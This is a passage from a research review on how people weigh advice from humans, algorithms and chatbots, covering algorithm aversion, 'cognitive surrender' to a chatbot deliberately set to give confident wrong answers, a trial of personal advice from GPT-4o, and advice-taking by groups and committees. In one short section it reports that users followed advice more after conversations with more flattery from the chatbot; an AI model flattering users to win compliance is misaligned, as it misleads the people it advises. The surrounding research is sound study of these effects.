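People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still underuse it more. In a further experiment, with 671 people, some participants learned that the advice came from one randomly chosen person, and others that an algorithm had produced it from the estimates of 314 people. Participants gave the single person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34. The right weight is about 0.5 for an equal's estimate but close to 1 for an average of 314 estimates, so participants fell short by 0.26 with the person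 and by 0.66 with the algorithm.

Logg and colleagues compared 70 people who worked on national security, mostly for the American government, with 301 people recruited online. Both groups estimated a man's weight and forecast events such as whether Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union before July 2017. The professionals relied little on advice from any source. Among people who received advice from an algorithm, the professionals made less accurate forecasts than the laypeople.

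### How both results can be true

The two papers set people different problems.

| | Dietvorst and colleagues | Logg and colleagues, first three experiments |
|---|---|---|
| What people knew of the algorithm's record | Some had watched it make 10 or 15 forecasts and seen the right answers | Nothing |
| What they compared it with | Their own forecasts, or in one study another participant's | The same number with a different label |
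| How they could respond | Choose one source and reject the other | Move as far towards the advice as they liked |

The row about the record matters most. Dietvorst's participants who had not seen the model's forecasts either preferred the model to the human or were roughly indifferent, which broadly fits Logg's results. Logg and colleagues complain that other researchers cite Dietvorst's 2015 paper as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general, which it never claimed.

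People's preference for an algorithm also depends on whether the alternative is their own judgment. Logg and colleagues gave 403 people Dietvorst's airline task without any information about past performance. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the model, compared with 66% when it was their own. Some of what looks like distrust of machines is therefore the usual attachment to one's own opinion, which people would also show towards a human adviser.

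Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* reports another explanation, from Castel and colleagues, that Logg studied decisions on behalf of other people while most research on algorithm aversion studied decisions for oneself. This fits the two papers poorly, because Dietvorst's participants forecast other people's success, and Logg's competed for their own prizes when they guessed a man's weight or a song's position.

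Because the studies differed in what people had seen, it is also hard to say which result applies to ordinary life. A landlord who asks a program every week which tenants will pay late soon sees it make mistakes. If the same landlord asks it whether to buy another block of flats, they may never learn whether the answer was right, and will go on trusting or distrusting the program for other reasons.

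### What combining the studies shows

Qin and colleagues (2025) pooled 163 studies that compared AI with people. They proposed that people favour AI if they think it is more capable than a person at the task and that the task doesn't require attention to the individual case, and that they favour the person if either condition fails. A landlord might therefore prefer a program's forecast of next winter's heating costs, but a friend's opinion on how to treat a tenant whose husband has just died. Because both conditions depend on what people believe, their preference for a given task can change as they learn what AI can do.

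That may already be happening. A 2025 meta-analysis of 440 effects from consumer research found a small average preference for humans (d = −0.21, or about a fifth of a standard deviation). If one person rated an AI and another rated a human in the same role, the human would get the higher rating about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if people had no preference. The preference has also shrunk over the years, so the average probably overstates what a similar experiment would find today.

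Another meta-analysis, of marketing studies, found that people prefer human advice when they have to act on it, but not when they only rate it. Studies that collect only ratings could therefore miss a reluctance to follow algorithmic advice when money is involved.

### What people say they prefer

*In Praise of Computation* reports preliminary findings that people were about equally divided when asked to make a simple choice between a human being and an algorithm in a range of settings. Many switched to the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others given the same information did not.

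Studies disagree on whether people follow algorithms more readily than their stated opinions suggest. Marketing researchers found more reluctance in action than in ratings, while Logg found that participants with something at stake in their estimates gave the algorithm more weight. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) lists older studies that conflict with Logg's result, including one by Önkal and colleagues in which people gave experts' forecasts more weight than algorithms' forecasts.

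The studies disagree partly because they compared algorithms with different kinds of people. Önkal's participants could follow an expert, whereas Logg's could follow anonymous members of the public. In a 2006 study by Marianne Promberger and Jonathan Baron, people who imagined themselves as patients followed a recommendation to have an operation more often when it came from a doctor than when it came from a computer. Since nobody told them how accurate either was, favoring the doctor may have been reasonable. People could easily prefer a doctor's advice to a program's, and a program's to a stranger's, without favoring or distrusting machines in general.

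A stated preference also concerns a type of adviser, while the weight of advice measures how much one answer changes the judgment of someone who has seen it. A landlord might say she would never let a computer decide about her tenants, yet change her mind when its advice includes something she had forgotten.

### Wrong answers from a chatbot

The algorithms in these experiments supplied a number, usually with one line about where it came from. A chatbot responds only when asked, and it answers in sentences and gives reasons. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested what people do when some of a chatbot's answers are wrong.

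Participants worked on seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a similar puzzle, a pot and its lid cost 22 euros together, and the pot costs 20 euros more than the lid. Most people first think the lid costs 2 euros, but it costs 1. Beside each puzzle was a chat window with GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, which participants could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, at random, with a short, confident explanation either way.

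In the first experiment, 121 people without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Another 238 people had a chatbot and opened the chat on slightly more than half of them. They solved 71.0% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% of those on which it was set to be wrong. When participants opened the chat and got a wrong answer, they submitted it 79.8% of the time.

Two more experiments changed the conditions for half of their participants. One, with 485 people, gave that half only 30 seconds per puzzle. The other, with 450, paid that half 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery, and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. The table shows how often participants who had opened the chat followed its advice.

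| Experiment and condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92.7% | 79.8% | 13 |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 6 |
| Second, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −5 |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 8 |
| Third, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 35 |

Across all three experiments, participants followed 73.2% of the wrong answers they saw. They rejected 19.7% and solved the puzzle, and rejected the other 7.1% but still got the puzzle wrong.

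Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, which they define as taking over an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from *cognitive offloading*, in which someone hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it, as with a calculator. They counted following a wrong answer as surrender, but their experiments did not record what participants were thinking, so some may have considered the answer and been convinced.

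The share of wrong answers that people followed also overstates the chatbot's influence, because it measures agreement, and people tend to reach those wrong answers by themselves. Shaw and Nave did not ask for a first answer, so nobody can count how many participants switched. But they assigned chatbots at random, which allows a rough estimate. The chatbot's wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 points over all puzzles, and people opened the chat on 52.8% of those puzzles. If an unopened chat window has no effect, opening it lowered accuracy by about 27 points. So of every 80 people who followed a wrong answer, about 27 would otherwise have solved the puzzle, and the others would have got it wrong anyway.

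By the same calculation, opening the chat added about 46 points when the answer was right. Participants couldn't know that the experimenters had tampered with the chatbot, and someone who expects it to be right nearly every time has good reason to follow it. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be sensible when the system is better than the person using it. On these puzzles it was also an avoidable risk, since checking takes a few seconds. For example, anyone who adds the price of a 2-euro lid to that of a 22-euro pot can see that the answer is wrong.

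Few participants seem to have noticed when the chatbot was wrong. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot rated their confidence in their answers at 77%, compared with 65% for people without it. Their accuracy was only about 5 points higher, averaged across puzzles with right and wrong advice. People who happened to receive more wrong answers from the chatbot were not clearly less confident.

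### What time limits and feedback changed

In the second experiment, the time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on the one puzzle that came without a chatbot. When the chatbot's answers were right, participants who consulted it on at least two puzzles did better under the limit than unaided people with unlimited time. When its answers were wrong, they solved only 12.1%. Hurried participants followed wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, but the difference between the hurried and unhurried groups could be due to chance.

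In Shaw and Nave's study, pay and feedback raised the rate at which participants rejected wrong answers from 20.0% to 42.3%. Participants also followed right answers slightly more often. Dietvorst's participants, by contrast, turned away from a model altogether after seeing it make mistakes. This is probably because they had to accept or reject the model for all the remaining forecasts and couldn't tell its good ones from its bad ones, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants could check each answer.

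The experiment can't separate the effects of the money and the feedback, because participants got both or neither. Participants who got both still followed well over half of the wrong answers.

People who said they trusted AI more followed wrong answers more often, and people who scored higher on a short reasoning test followed them less often. Shaw and Nave point out that their puzzles test one kind of thinking in a single session, so the results may not carry over to someone who has used the same system every day for a year.

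### Advice about one's own life

Many people ask chatbots about matters that, unlike puzzles, have no single correct answer. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a trial at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. The 2,302 participants were chosen to represent the British population. Most of them spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two or three weeks later, everyone reported whether they had followed its advice.

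In the groups that discussed a personal matter, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the people who had talked about hobbies. Giving the chatbot personal details beforehand raised the share from 73.6% to 77.7%. Software rated how weighty the advice was from the transcripts, and people followed weighty advice about as often as trivial advice. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

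These figures are weaker evidence of deference than they seem. The trial had no human adviser, so it can't show whether people would have followed a friend or a doctor less. Participants reported their own behaviour, and some may have misremembered or wanted to please the researchers. Many were probably advised to do something they already had in mind, such as going for walks or updating a CV. The high rate among people who talked about hobbies suggests that answering "yes" was easy.

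The advice did not make people happier. Well-being was slightly lower right after a conversation about a personal problem than after one about hobbies, and the difference had disappeared by the second survey. People who followed advice improved more than those who didn't, but this was equally true in the hobby group, so people who are ready to change something may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Luettgau and colleagues removed potentially harmful messages before participants could see them, so the trial tested a safer chatbot than the ordinary version, though only 0.09% of messages were affected.

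### Moral advice

Some of these conversations must have touched on right and wrong, since 70.5% of the people who discussed relationships reported following the advice, and relationship problems often involve what one person owes another. The landlord's question about how lenient to be is also a moral one. Qin and colleagues' account predicts that people will take it to a human, because the answer depends on the particular tenant and most people probably don't think a machine is the better judge. But the trial suggests that a preference for human advice needn't protect someone who has asked a chatbot instead, since the preference affects whom people consult but may have little effect once they have an answer.

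Researchers can't score people's answers to moral questions against an answer key, as they can with puzzles, and Shaw and Nave name moral judgment as one of the areas where their account still needs testing. The person receiving the advice has the same problem. She can check the answer to a puzzle about the price of a pot and its lid by adding the two prices, but she has no similar way to check whether forgiving a month's rent would be fair.

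Without a way to check advice, people may go by how it makes them feel. In the trial, a general measure of how much the chatbot tried to please its user did not predict whether people followed its advice. When Luettgau and colleagues analyzed parts of that measure separately, they found that people followed advice more often after conversations with more flattery. This finding needs confirmation because it came from searching the data afterwards. If it holds, it would be worrying for a landlord who wants to hear that she has been generous enough.

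### Why judges discount and chatbot users defer

In estimation experiments, people move about two fifths of the way towards advice, and in Shaw and Nave's experiments they followed three quarters of the wrong answers they saw. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that chatbots are unusually influential because companies train them to be helpful, which makes them seem experienced and credible. That may be part of the explanation, but the Milan participants discounted advice they knew came from a machine, so how people encounter the advice must also be part of it.

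Unlike judges in estimation experiments, Shaw and Nave's participants could open the chat before thinking about the puzzle. Those who did had no answer of their own to defend, like the judges whom Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel kept from forming an opinion first.

Chatbot users also decide when to get advice. In the first experiment they left the chat closed on nearly half of the puzzles, and the 79.8% figure excludes those puzzles. If every unopened chat counts as a refusal, participants followed a wrong answer on about 42% of the puzzles where one was available. That is close to the two fifths found in the estimation experiments, but the 42% is a share of puzzles, while the two fifths is a share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice.

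People can move an estimate part of the way toward the advice they receive, but someone choosing between a lid that costs 1 euro and one that costs 2 has to adopt the advice or reject it.

Chatbots also give reasons for their advice. A judge who sees only a stranger's number knows her own reasons better than the adviser's. A chatbot user may be in the opposite position, with a complete, fluent explanation from the chatbot and only a hunch of her own. Arguments of this kind swayed many investors in the savings experiment.

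Finally, people expect a chatbot to know more than a peer. A student has no reason to think that another student knows better when the Suez Canal opened, but most people have seen a chatbot answer questions that they couldn't. This fits Qin and colleagues' condition about capability, so some of the deference is deserved. However, the expectation comes from the chatbot's general reputation and doesn't fall when a particular answer is wrong.

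Shaw and Nave did not vary these features one at a time, so their relative importance is still a guess. But the features can change within one person's day. A landlord who marks which tenants should get a warning before looking at her AI adviser's recommendation is in much the same position as a judge in Milan. If she starts by giving the AI a list of late payers and asking what to do, she is closer to the people with the puzzles, and the same adviser will probably have far more influence on her letters.

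## Groups and committees as takers of advice

The landlord decides alone, but if a housing association owned the flats, a committee might decide about the letters. Its members would probably discuss the late payers before they heard from an adviser. The committee would then be the judge, with a joint first opinion and a joint final answer. Groups make many of the most important decisions in government and business, but nearly all advice experiments study one person at a time.

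### Pairs compared with individuals

Minson and Mueller's *The Cost of Collaboration* (2012) tested whether deciding together changes how people use advice. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One*, 252 people estimated nine quantities about American geography, population and commerce, alone or with a partner after discussion. They then saw the estimates of another person or pair and could revise their own. Each round carried a $30 bonus, which shrank as their errors grew.

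In a study by Minson and Mueller, individuals gave advice a weight of 0.32 and pairs gave it 0.20. Pairs were more confident in their own estimates, but no better than individuals at judging whether they or the adviser was closer to the correct answer. Their first estimates were slightly more accurate than those of individuals, but this advantage disappeared after revision. Minson and Mueller calculated that the pairs' final estimates would have been significantly more accurate if they had given advice as much weight as individuals did.

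Minson told the Association that going from one decision-maker to two brings the largest gain, and that each further person adds less. An outside adviser is also a further person, so this pattern implies that advice is worth less to a pair than to someone working alone.

### What one more opinion is worth to a group

Thomas Schultze, Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt argued in 2013 that a pair's joint estimate already contains two opinions, so a third opinion deserves a third of the weight rather than half.

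Suppose that *n* people have independent and unbiased errors with the same variance, σ², and that the group's estimate is the average of theirs. The group's error variance is then σ²/n, while an outside adviser as good as any one member has a variance of σ². The formula for the best weight when errors are independent gives

(σ²/n) ÷ (σ²/n + σ²) = 1/(n + 1)

The best weight on the advice is 0.5 for one person, 0.33 for a pair and 0.2 for a group of four. At these weights, the advice reduces typical error by 29% for one person, 18% for a pair and 11% for a group of four. If the advice is the average of two people's opinions, the best weight is 0.67 for one person and 0.5 for a pair.

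Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt compared the weights in the 2012 experiment with this rule. The last column of the table shows the weights that Minson and Mueller considered right in their reply.

| Judge and adviser | Weight given | Deserved under the 1/(n + 1) rule | Deserved according to Minson and Mueller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair advised by a pair | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pair advised by one person | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
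| One person advised by a pair | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| One person advised by one person | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Under the rule, pairs fell short by 0.22 on average and individuals by 0.26, a difference that could be chance.

Minson and Mueller (2013) replied that the rule assumes independent opinions, which their pairs didn't have. Partners had started talking without first writing down their own estimates, as people often do at work. The pairs' average error was 17% larger than it would have been if two people had worked separately and averaged their answers. Minson and Mueller also calculated the weights that would have brought the final estimates to the correct answers. These were all close to 0.5, even when a pair heard from one person. Pairs fell short of these weights by 0.32 and individuals by 0.16.

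How much accuracy the pairs lost by giving advice too little weight depends on how good their own estimates were. A weight of 0.19 on one person's advice makes a pair's typical error 4% or 5% larger than necessary if the pair's own estimate is as good as the average of two independent ones, and 18% larger if it is no better than one person's.

### Three more experiments

Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt published three more experiments in 2019, with about 800 German students. Pairs again gave advice less weight than individuals did, at 0.23 compared with 0.36 in the first experiment and about 0.2 compared with 0.3 in the other two.

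In the last two experiments, some pairs started discussing at once and others wrote down separate estimates first. On the questions translated from the 2012 experiment, individuals missed by 16.2 percentage points on average across all three experiments, pairs who started discussing at once by 15.3, and pairs who wrote first by 14.2. Minson and Mueller were therefore right that immediate discussion wastes some of the second person's knowledge, but not all of it. Advice to a pair that starts by talking probably deserves a weight between 0.33 and 0.5.

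Pairs gave advice almost the same weight whether or not they had written first. Schultze and his co-authors conclude that people believe two people judge better than one, and don't notice when the two judgments in their own pair are no longer independent. In this account, pairs discount advice egocentrically as much as individuals do, then reduce its weight further because there are two of them. This predicts that a pair will give advice two thirds of the weight an individual gives it, and the average across the three experiments differed from this prediction by less than a thousandth.

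The fit is impressive, but if people understood how averaging works, they would also give more weight to advice from a pair than to advice from one person. They didn't in 2012 or in the first of the new experiments. People seem to consider the number of people on their own side but not on the adviser's, which looks more like ordinary self-regard than statistical reasoning.

The experiments also weaken the claim that pairs discount advice because they are confident. Pairs were more confident than individuals in all three experiments, but their greater confidence explained only about a tenth of the difference in how much weight pairs and individuals gave to advice.

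Schultze and his co-authors extend their prediction to groups of n people by multiplying 1/(n + 1) by the ratio of the weight individuals give advice to the weight it deserves. If individuals give advice a weight of 0.30 when it deserves 0.50, the predicted weight for a group of four is 0.12. Nobody had tested this when they proposed it, and larger groups may behave differently, since only a group of three or more can have a majority and a minority.

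### Errors and confidence inside the group

On the 2012 questions, pairs of German students gave estimates on opposite sides of the truth only 9% of the time, so most of their errors were shared. If the adviser shares those errors too, the advice should still get a weight of 1/(n + 1), because no weight can remove a bias that everyone has.

Advice deserves more weight than the simple rule gives it when members share errors with one another but not with the adviser. Members can come to share errors by reading the same briefing, or by adjusting from a figure named by the first person to speak. Suppose that the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.5 and the adviser's errors are unrelated to theirs. A pair should then give the advice a weight of 0.43, and a group of four should give it 0.38. The weight should never fall below a third, however large the group. A committee of twelve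 that applied the simple rule would give the advice a weight of 0.08.

Members can't easily notice this, because agreement feels the same whether or not they reached it separately. In the first German experiment, pairs and individuals were equally accurate on the translated questions, with average errors of 15.8 points, but pairs were more confident, rating their confidence at 2.98 out of 5 compared with 2.70 for individuals.

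Discussion can also make a group much more accurate. WBGO (2018) reports an experiment by Joaquin Navajas and colleagues with a large audience at a public event. People estimated eight quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and then discussed four of them in groups of five to reach a joint answer. The average of these joint answers was more accurate than the average of the whole crowd. Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* describes a laboratory version in which the average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all 5,180 people at the event. Participants most often said that they had shared arguments and reasoned together in the discussion.

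This seems to contradict Minson and Mueller's results, but the audience members made individual estimates before they talked, as the more accurate German pairs did. The groups also had no contact with one another, so a mistake that spread within one couldn't reach the others. A committee that wants a second opinion might therefore learn more by asking another committee that hasn't heard its conclusion than by adding members.

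Groups also spread responsibility, which could reduce their interest in outside advice. If some people consult advisers partly to avoid carrying a serious decision alone, as Harvey and Fischer suggested, committee members have less need for advisers because they already share the decision. The experiments with pairs can't test this, because a wrong answer harmed nobody outside the pair and no outsider could blame anyone for it.

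### A chair with the final say

Neither partner in these pairs had authority over the other. A committee whose chair makes the final decision is closer to a judge with several advisers than to a group of equals.

The chair has to decide how many independent opinions the committee's view contains. Suppose that she and four members agree, and an equally competent outsider disagrees. If all five reached their view separately, the outsider's opinion should get a weight of 0.17. If the chair announced her opinion at the start and the others went along with it, the committee has in effect one opinion, and the outsider's should get about 0.5. She sees a five-to-one split in both cases. Since people with power tend to use less advice, she may also be quicker to assume that the members agreed independently, which favours her own view.

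Treffenstädt discusses the idea that judge and adviser have a *psychological contract*, a set of unspoken expectations about what each owes the other. Advisers offer their opinions as help and expect the judge to use them. A chair who works with the same members every month has reason to meet this expectation, because they could stop contributing. She has much less to lose by disappointing an outsider she consults once. This would push committees towards their own members' views even when the outsider's is better, though this is an inference from the theory and not an experimental result.

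### Advice before or after the group agrees

In a 2011 online discussion of Minson and Mueller's *The cost of collaboration*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier suggested that pairs might use advice better if they heard it before they talked. If two partners disagree, he argued, the advice will often support one of them and help them work out whose answer is closer to correct. If they already agree, neither will argue for the advice, and together they can think of more reasons for their answer than one person could.

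Minson agreed that the timing would matter but doubted the explanation. She mentioned one of her studies, in which participants had to consider a peer's reasons explicitly. They discounted the peer's estimate even more, because they thought the reasons were worse than their own.

In *Advice taking by groups*, Larson, Tindale and Yoon (2020) tested whether groups discount advice differently when they have agreed on an answer before seeing it. Individuals and pairs received advice on 15 general knowledge questions whose answers were percentages. Half the pairs had to agree on an answer before they saw the advice, and the experimenters kept the other half from doing so. The researchers predicted that pairs who had already agreed would discount advice more than individuals do, and that pairs who hadn't agreed and whose members' initial answers were far apart would discount it less. The results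 supported most of their five hypotheses. The researchers suggest that the effort to reach consensus makes members want to regard the question as closed.

Separate written estimates keep members' errors independent and improve the group's own answer, but agreeing on a joint answer makes the group less willing to listen to outside advice. A committee can therefore have members write down their views and then hear the advice before they start to negotiate. Hearing advice before forming any opinion is riskier. Yaniv et al. (2012) suggest that judges without an opinion of their own attend to all the opinions in front of them, which helps when there are several independent ones. But with a single adviser, every member might start from the same figure.

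### Groups advised by AI

Only a few experiments have studied groups with an AI adviser, and the recent ones are too small or too different from one another to support many firm conclusions.

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) ran the largest comparison of groups with individuals, reported in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* They recruited 326 people online to predict whether criminal defendants in Florida would reoffend within two years. Participants saw each defendant's record and the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used. Ninety-three participants worked alone, and the rest worked in chat groups meant for three, which had to reach a unanimous answer.

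Groups agreed with the program more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, and were no more accurate overall. That isn't surprising, because the program was right on only 57% of the cases in the main task. If a group agrees with such a program on 10 more cases out of 100, regardless of whether the program is right, the group gains only about one correct answer.

The chat logs show that members sometimes used the program's prediction as a starting point for their own opinions and sometimes as a tiebreaker when they disagreed. This may explain why these groups relied on advice more than individuals did, while Minson and Mueller's pairs relied on it less. The pairs had already settled on an answer before they saw the advice, but the chat groups saw the prediction before they discussed the case. Groups whose members had judged similar defendants differently in an earlier session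 relied on the program less, but they were no more accurate.

Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, varied the timing of an AI's advice. Italian students answered 19 logic puzzles alone, then received help from a simulated chatbot that was right on 13 of them. Some discussed each puzzle in groups of four before they saw the chatbot's answer, others saw the answer before their group discussed the puzzle, and 22 worked without a group.

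Groups that saw the chatbot's answer first ended with 79% of the puzzles right, groups that discussed first with 75%, and students on their own with 69%. The groups that discussed first relied on the chatbot less. The paper lists six groups in all, though its error totals fit seven, and either number is too small for a four-point difference to be meaningful. The groups that discussed first also had one minute to consider the chatbot's answer, while the others had two.

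In the groups that discussed first, a vote weighted by members' confidence would have produced 38 errors, discussion reduced these to 32, and the final answers after the chatbot's advice contained 19. These figures don't support Natali and colleagues' conclusion that discussion with peers is still the most powerful way to improve people's performance.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams in a question-answering game with two AI advisers. Teams switched to the right answer 82% of the time when both AIs gave it, compared with 68% on average. When one AI gave the right answer but the other agreed with the team's wrong one, the team failed to switch 64.5% of the time. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, more than 10% of the teams that had been right abandoned their answer. Strong teams tended to ignore good advice and weak teams tended to accept bad advice, so skill at the game didn't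 predict skill at using the AIs.

The study had no individuals for comparison, so it can't show whether teams handle AI advice differently from people on their own. Teams in the study did treat agreement between two AIs as evidence, which is reasonable if the two make different mistakes. But AIs trained on much the same text may share many mistakes. A team that counts two such AIs as separate advisers makes the same error as a committee that counts its members' opinions as independent after one member has persuaded the rest.

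## Arranging a consultation so that good advice is used

Whoever sets up a consultation makes several choices before anyone gives advice, including who speaks first, how many advisers there are, what the judge sees and who has the last word. The landlord makes these choices each time she opens her AI adviser, probably without noticing. A firm that gives its staff an AI adviser makes them for all of them at once.

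### Answering before the advice arrives

A judge who writes down her own answer first has something to compare the advice with, but she then tends to defend that answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for both effects from ten datasets in which people chose between two answers with an AI's advice, such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous, whether a video was a deepfake or whether an offender would be rearrested. People kept their first answer 80% of the time when it was right and the AI was wrong, but switched only 34% of the time when it was wrong and the AI was right.

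Shaw and Nave's participants could open a chatbot before thinking about a puzzle, and they gave up right answers much more easily. If those who opened the chat would have done as well unaided as people without a chatbot, its wrong answers misled roughly 60% of those who would otherwise have been right, compared with 20% in the ten datasets. The tasks were very different, so the timing of the advice can't explain the whole gap, but it probably explains some of it.

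The better order depends on what the judge can add. If she knows things the adviser doesn't, as the landlord does about her tenants, answering first keeps that knowledge in the decision. If the adviser is clearly better and she has nothing to add, answering first mostly gives her a position to defend. She could also write down what she knows ("he is in hospital") but not what she would do. That would record her knowledge without committing her to a conclusion, though none of these experiments tested it.

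### Reasons, and what the adviser doesn't know

Judges know their own reasons but not the adviser's, yet showing them an AI adviser's reasons has not clearly helped them use its advice. Four of the ten datasets included versions in which the AI explained its judgments, 16 versions in all. Berger and colleagues found no clear sign that explanations made people better at telling right advice from wrong, or more willing to follow it. Expert dermatologists were no more accurate when the advice came with an explanation. The savings experiment showed that people can be given a good argument for a wrong answer.

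Telling judges what the adviser's answer takes into account seems to help more. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, asked people to predict demand for 20 products with help from an algorithm's predictions. The researchers expected participants to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weight every time, whether or not they knew something the algorithm didn't. Participants did tend to do this, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

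Suppose an algorithm predicts that a baker will sell 100 loaves tomorrow. The baker tends to guess too high and would predict 120 for an ordinary day, but she knows that the school next door is closed, which will reduce sales by 30 and which the algorithm doesn't take into account. Her own prediction is therefore 90. If she averages the two predictions, she bakes 95 loaves, but the best answer is 70, the algorithm's 100 minus the 30 lost sales. On an ordinary day, averaging gives 110, when she would do better to use the algorithm's 100. Always averaging therefore gives the algorithm too much weight when she has information it lacks and too little when she doesn't.

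In a second experiment, telling people which facts the algorithm used, though not how it used them, reduced their error by 25%. A baker who knows that the algorithm looks only at past sales and the weather can see that it has missed the school. In a third experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues reduced error by 34% by steering people away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm.

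A related proposal, in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, is to ask a person how much the algorithm should adjust its prediction for information it lacks, and then feed the answer into the algorithm. In the paper's mathematical models, this gives more accurate predictions than asking for the person's own forecast, because that forecast also contains random error. The baker would say "30 fewer" instead of "90", and her habit of guessing too high would no longer affect the prediction.

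This works best when the judge can find out what information the adviser has. That is easy with a forecasting program that has a fixed list of inputs and harder with a chatbot, which may have learned many relevant facts in training. But a chatbot can't have information about a tenant's hospital stay unless someone has told it or given it access to the tenant's letters, and the landlord can check whether anyone has.

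### One adviser or several

Several advisers with different errors are better than one because their errors partly cancel when averaged. People can use more than one adviser at a time. In Liu and Sinchaisri's study, participants came close to taking a plain average of their own forecast and those of two AI systems.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested panels of one, three and five AIs. In the main study, 260 people in Japan each answered 50 questions of one of three kinds. They predicted whether an American earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to see their partner again. They answered, saw each AI's prediction with a short explanation, and answered again. Every AI was a decision tree, a simple program that sorts cases by a series of questions, and was right on 70% of the questions.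 Participants were right on 64% unaided.

Three AIs were better than one for income (73.7% right, compared with 70.6%) and for dating (a median of 68%, compared with 64%). They made no clear difference for reoffending. Five AIs were not reliably better than one on any task.

How much the AIs agreed mattered more than how many there were. The table shows what participants did when they had disagreed with the majority of a three-AI panel.

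| Task | Switched to a right majority, all three agreeing | Switched to a right majority, one AI dissenting | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority, all three agreeing | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority, one AI dissenting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenter made people much more likely to keep a right answer and much less likely to correct a wrong one. They became more cautious but not much better at telling good advice from bad. People also became more confident when the panel agreed and less confident when it didn't, which is reasonable.

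Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the failure of the larger panel to confusion, since accuracy did not improve after a three-to-two split. Participants arguably undervalued such splits. If five advisers are equally accurate and make independent errors, a three-to-two majority is as likely to be right as a lone adviser, because two votes on each side cancel out. Yet participants switched to the majority's answer on 21% to 30% of disagreements after a three-to-two split, and to a lone AI's answer on 33% to 54%. But they may have correctly sensed that advisers split on the hardest questions.

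The AIs also had a lot in common, because they had learned from the same 500 cases. If advisers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three would be right on 78% of questions and the majority of five on 84%. Overlapping errors would lower both figures and narrow the gap between them, so a fourth and fifth adviser of the same kind may have added little.

Tsuchiya and Baba point out that anyone can create a false majority by copying an AI. Giving the AIs faces, names and a conversational tone did not change accuracy or how often people followed them. Someone choosing a panel should therefore prefer two or three advisers who draw on different information, and show the judge any dissent.

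### Records, rewards and nudges

Figures on how good an adviser is help people rate the adviser, but the Milan participants who had them used the advice no better. Feedback on each answer is more promising. Combined with payment for accuracy, it roughly doubled how often Shaw and Nave's participants rejected a chatbot's wrong answers.

Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. On average, the interventions reduced aversion by 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect. Changes to the setting in which people encountered the algorithm had the largest effect, at 0.55. Capogrosso and colleagues recommend further tests of two simple measures: telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in a 2018 paper, cited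 by Cillo and colleagues, that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

These measures make people more receptive to an algorithm, which helps only if its advice is good enough to justify that. Telling people that thousands of others found a program useful is just as persuasive on the questions the program gets wrong. Before using such measures to encourage staff to use a tool, an organisation should check that the staff do better with the tool than without it.

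How often the adviser speaks may matter too. In the experiments in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), people predicted risks, and some received an algorithm's advice on only part of the cases. Those who received advice more often tended to accept it less often (a correlation of −0.23) and to be moved less by it (−0.29). The correlations are modest and may have other causes, but people could well stop attending to an adviser that comments on everything. The landlord's adviser might have more influence if it raised only the tenant in hospital and the one with the frozen account, and did not comment on the other letters.

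### Letting the judge combine opinions, or using a rule

In all these arrangements the judge hears the advice and then decides. Someone could instead set a rule in advance for combining the two opinions, or divide the cases between the person and the machine.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. According to MIT Sloan (2024), the combinations mostly fell short on decisions and showed more promise on creative tasks. They also tended to work where people were already better than the AI.

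In Berger's datasets, both the strongest and the weakest performers were more accurate with AI advice than without it. But when the AI is better than the person, the person tends to do worse than the AI alone because they sometimes overrule it when it is right.

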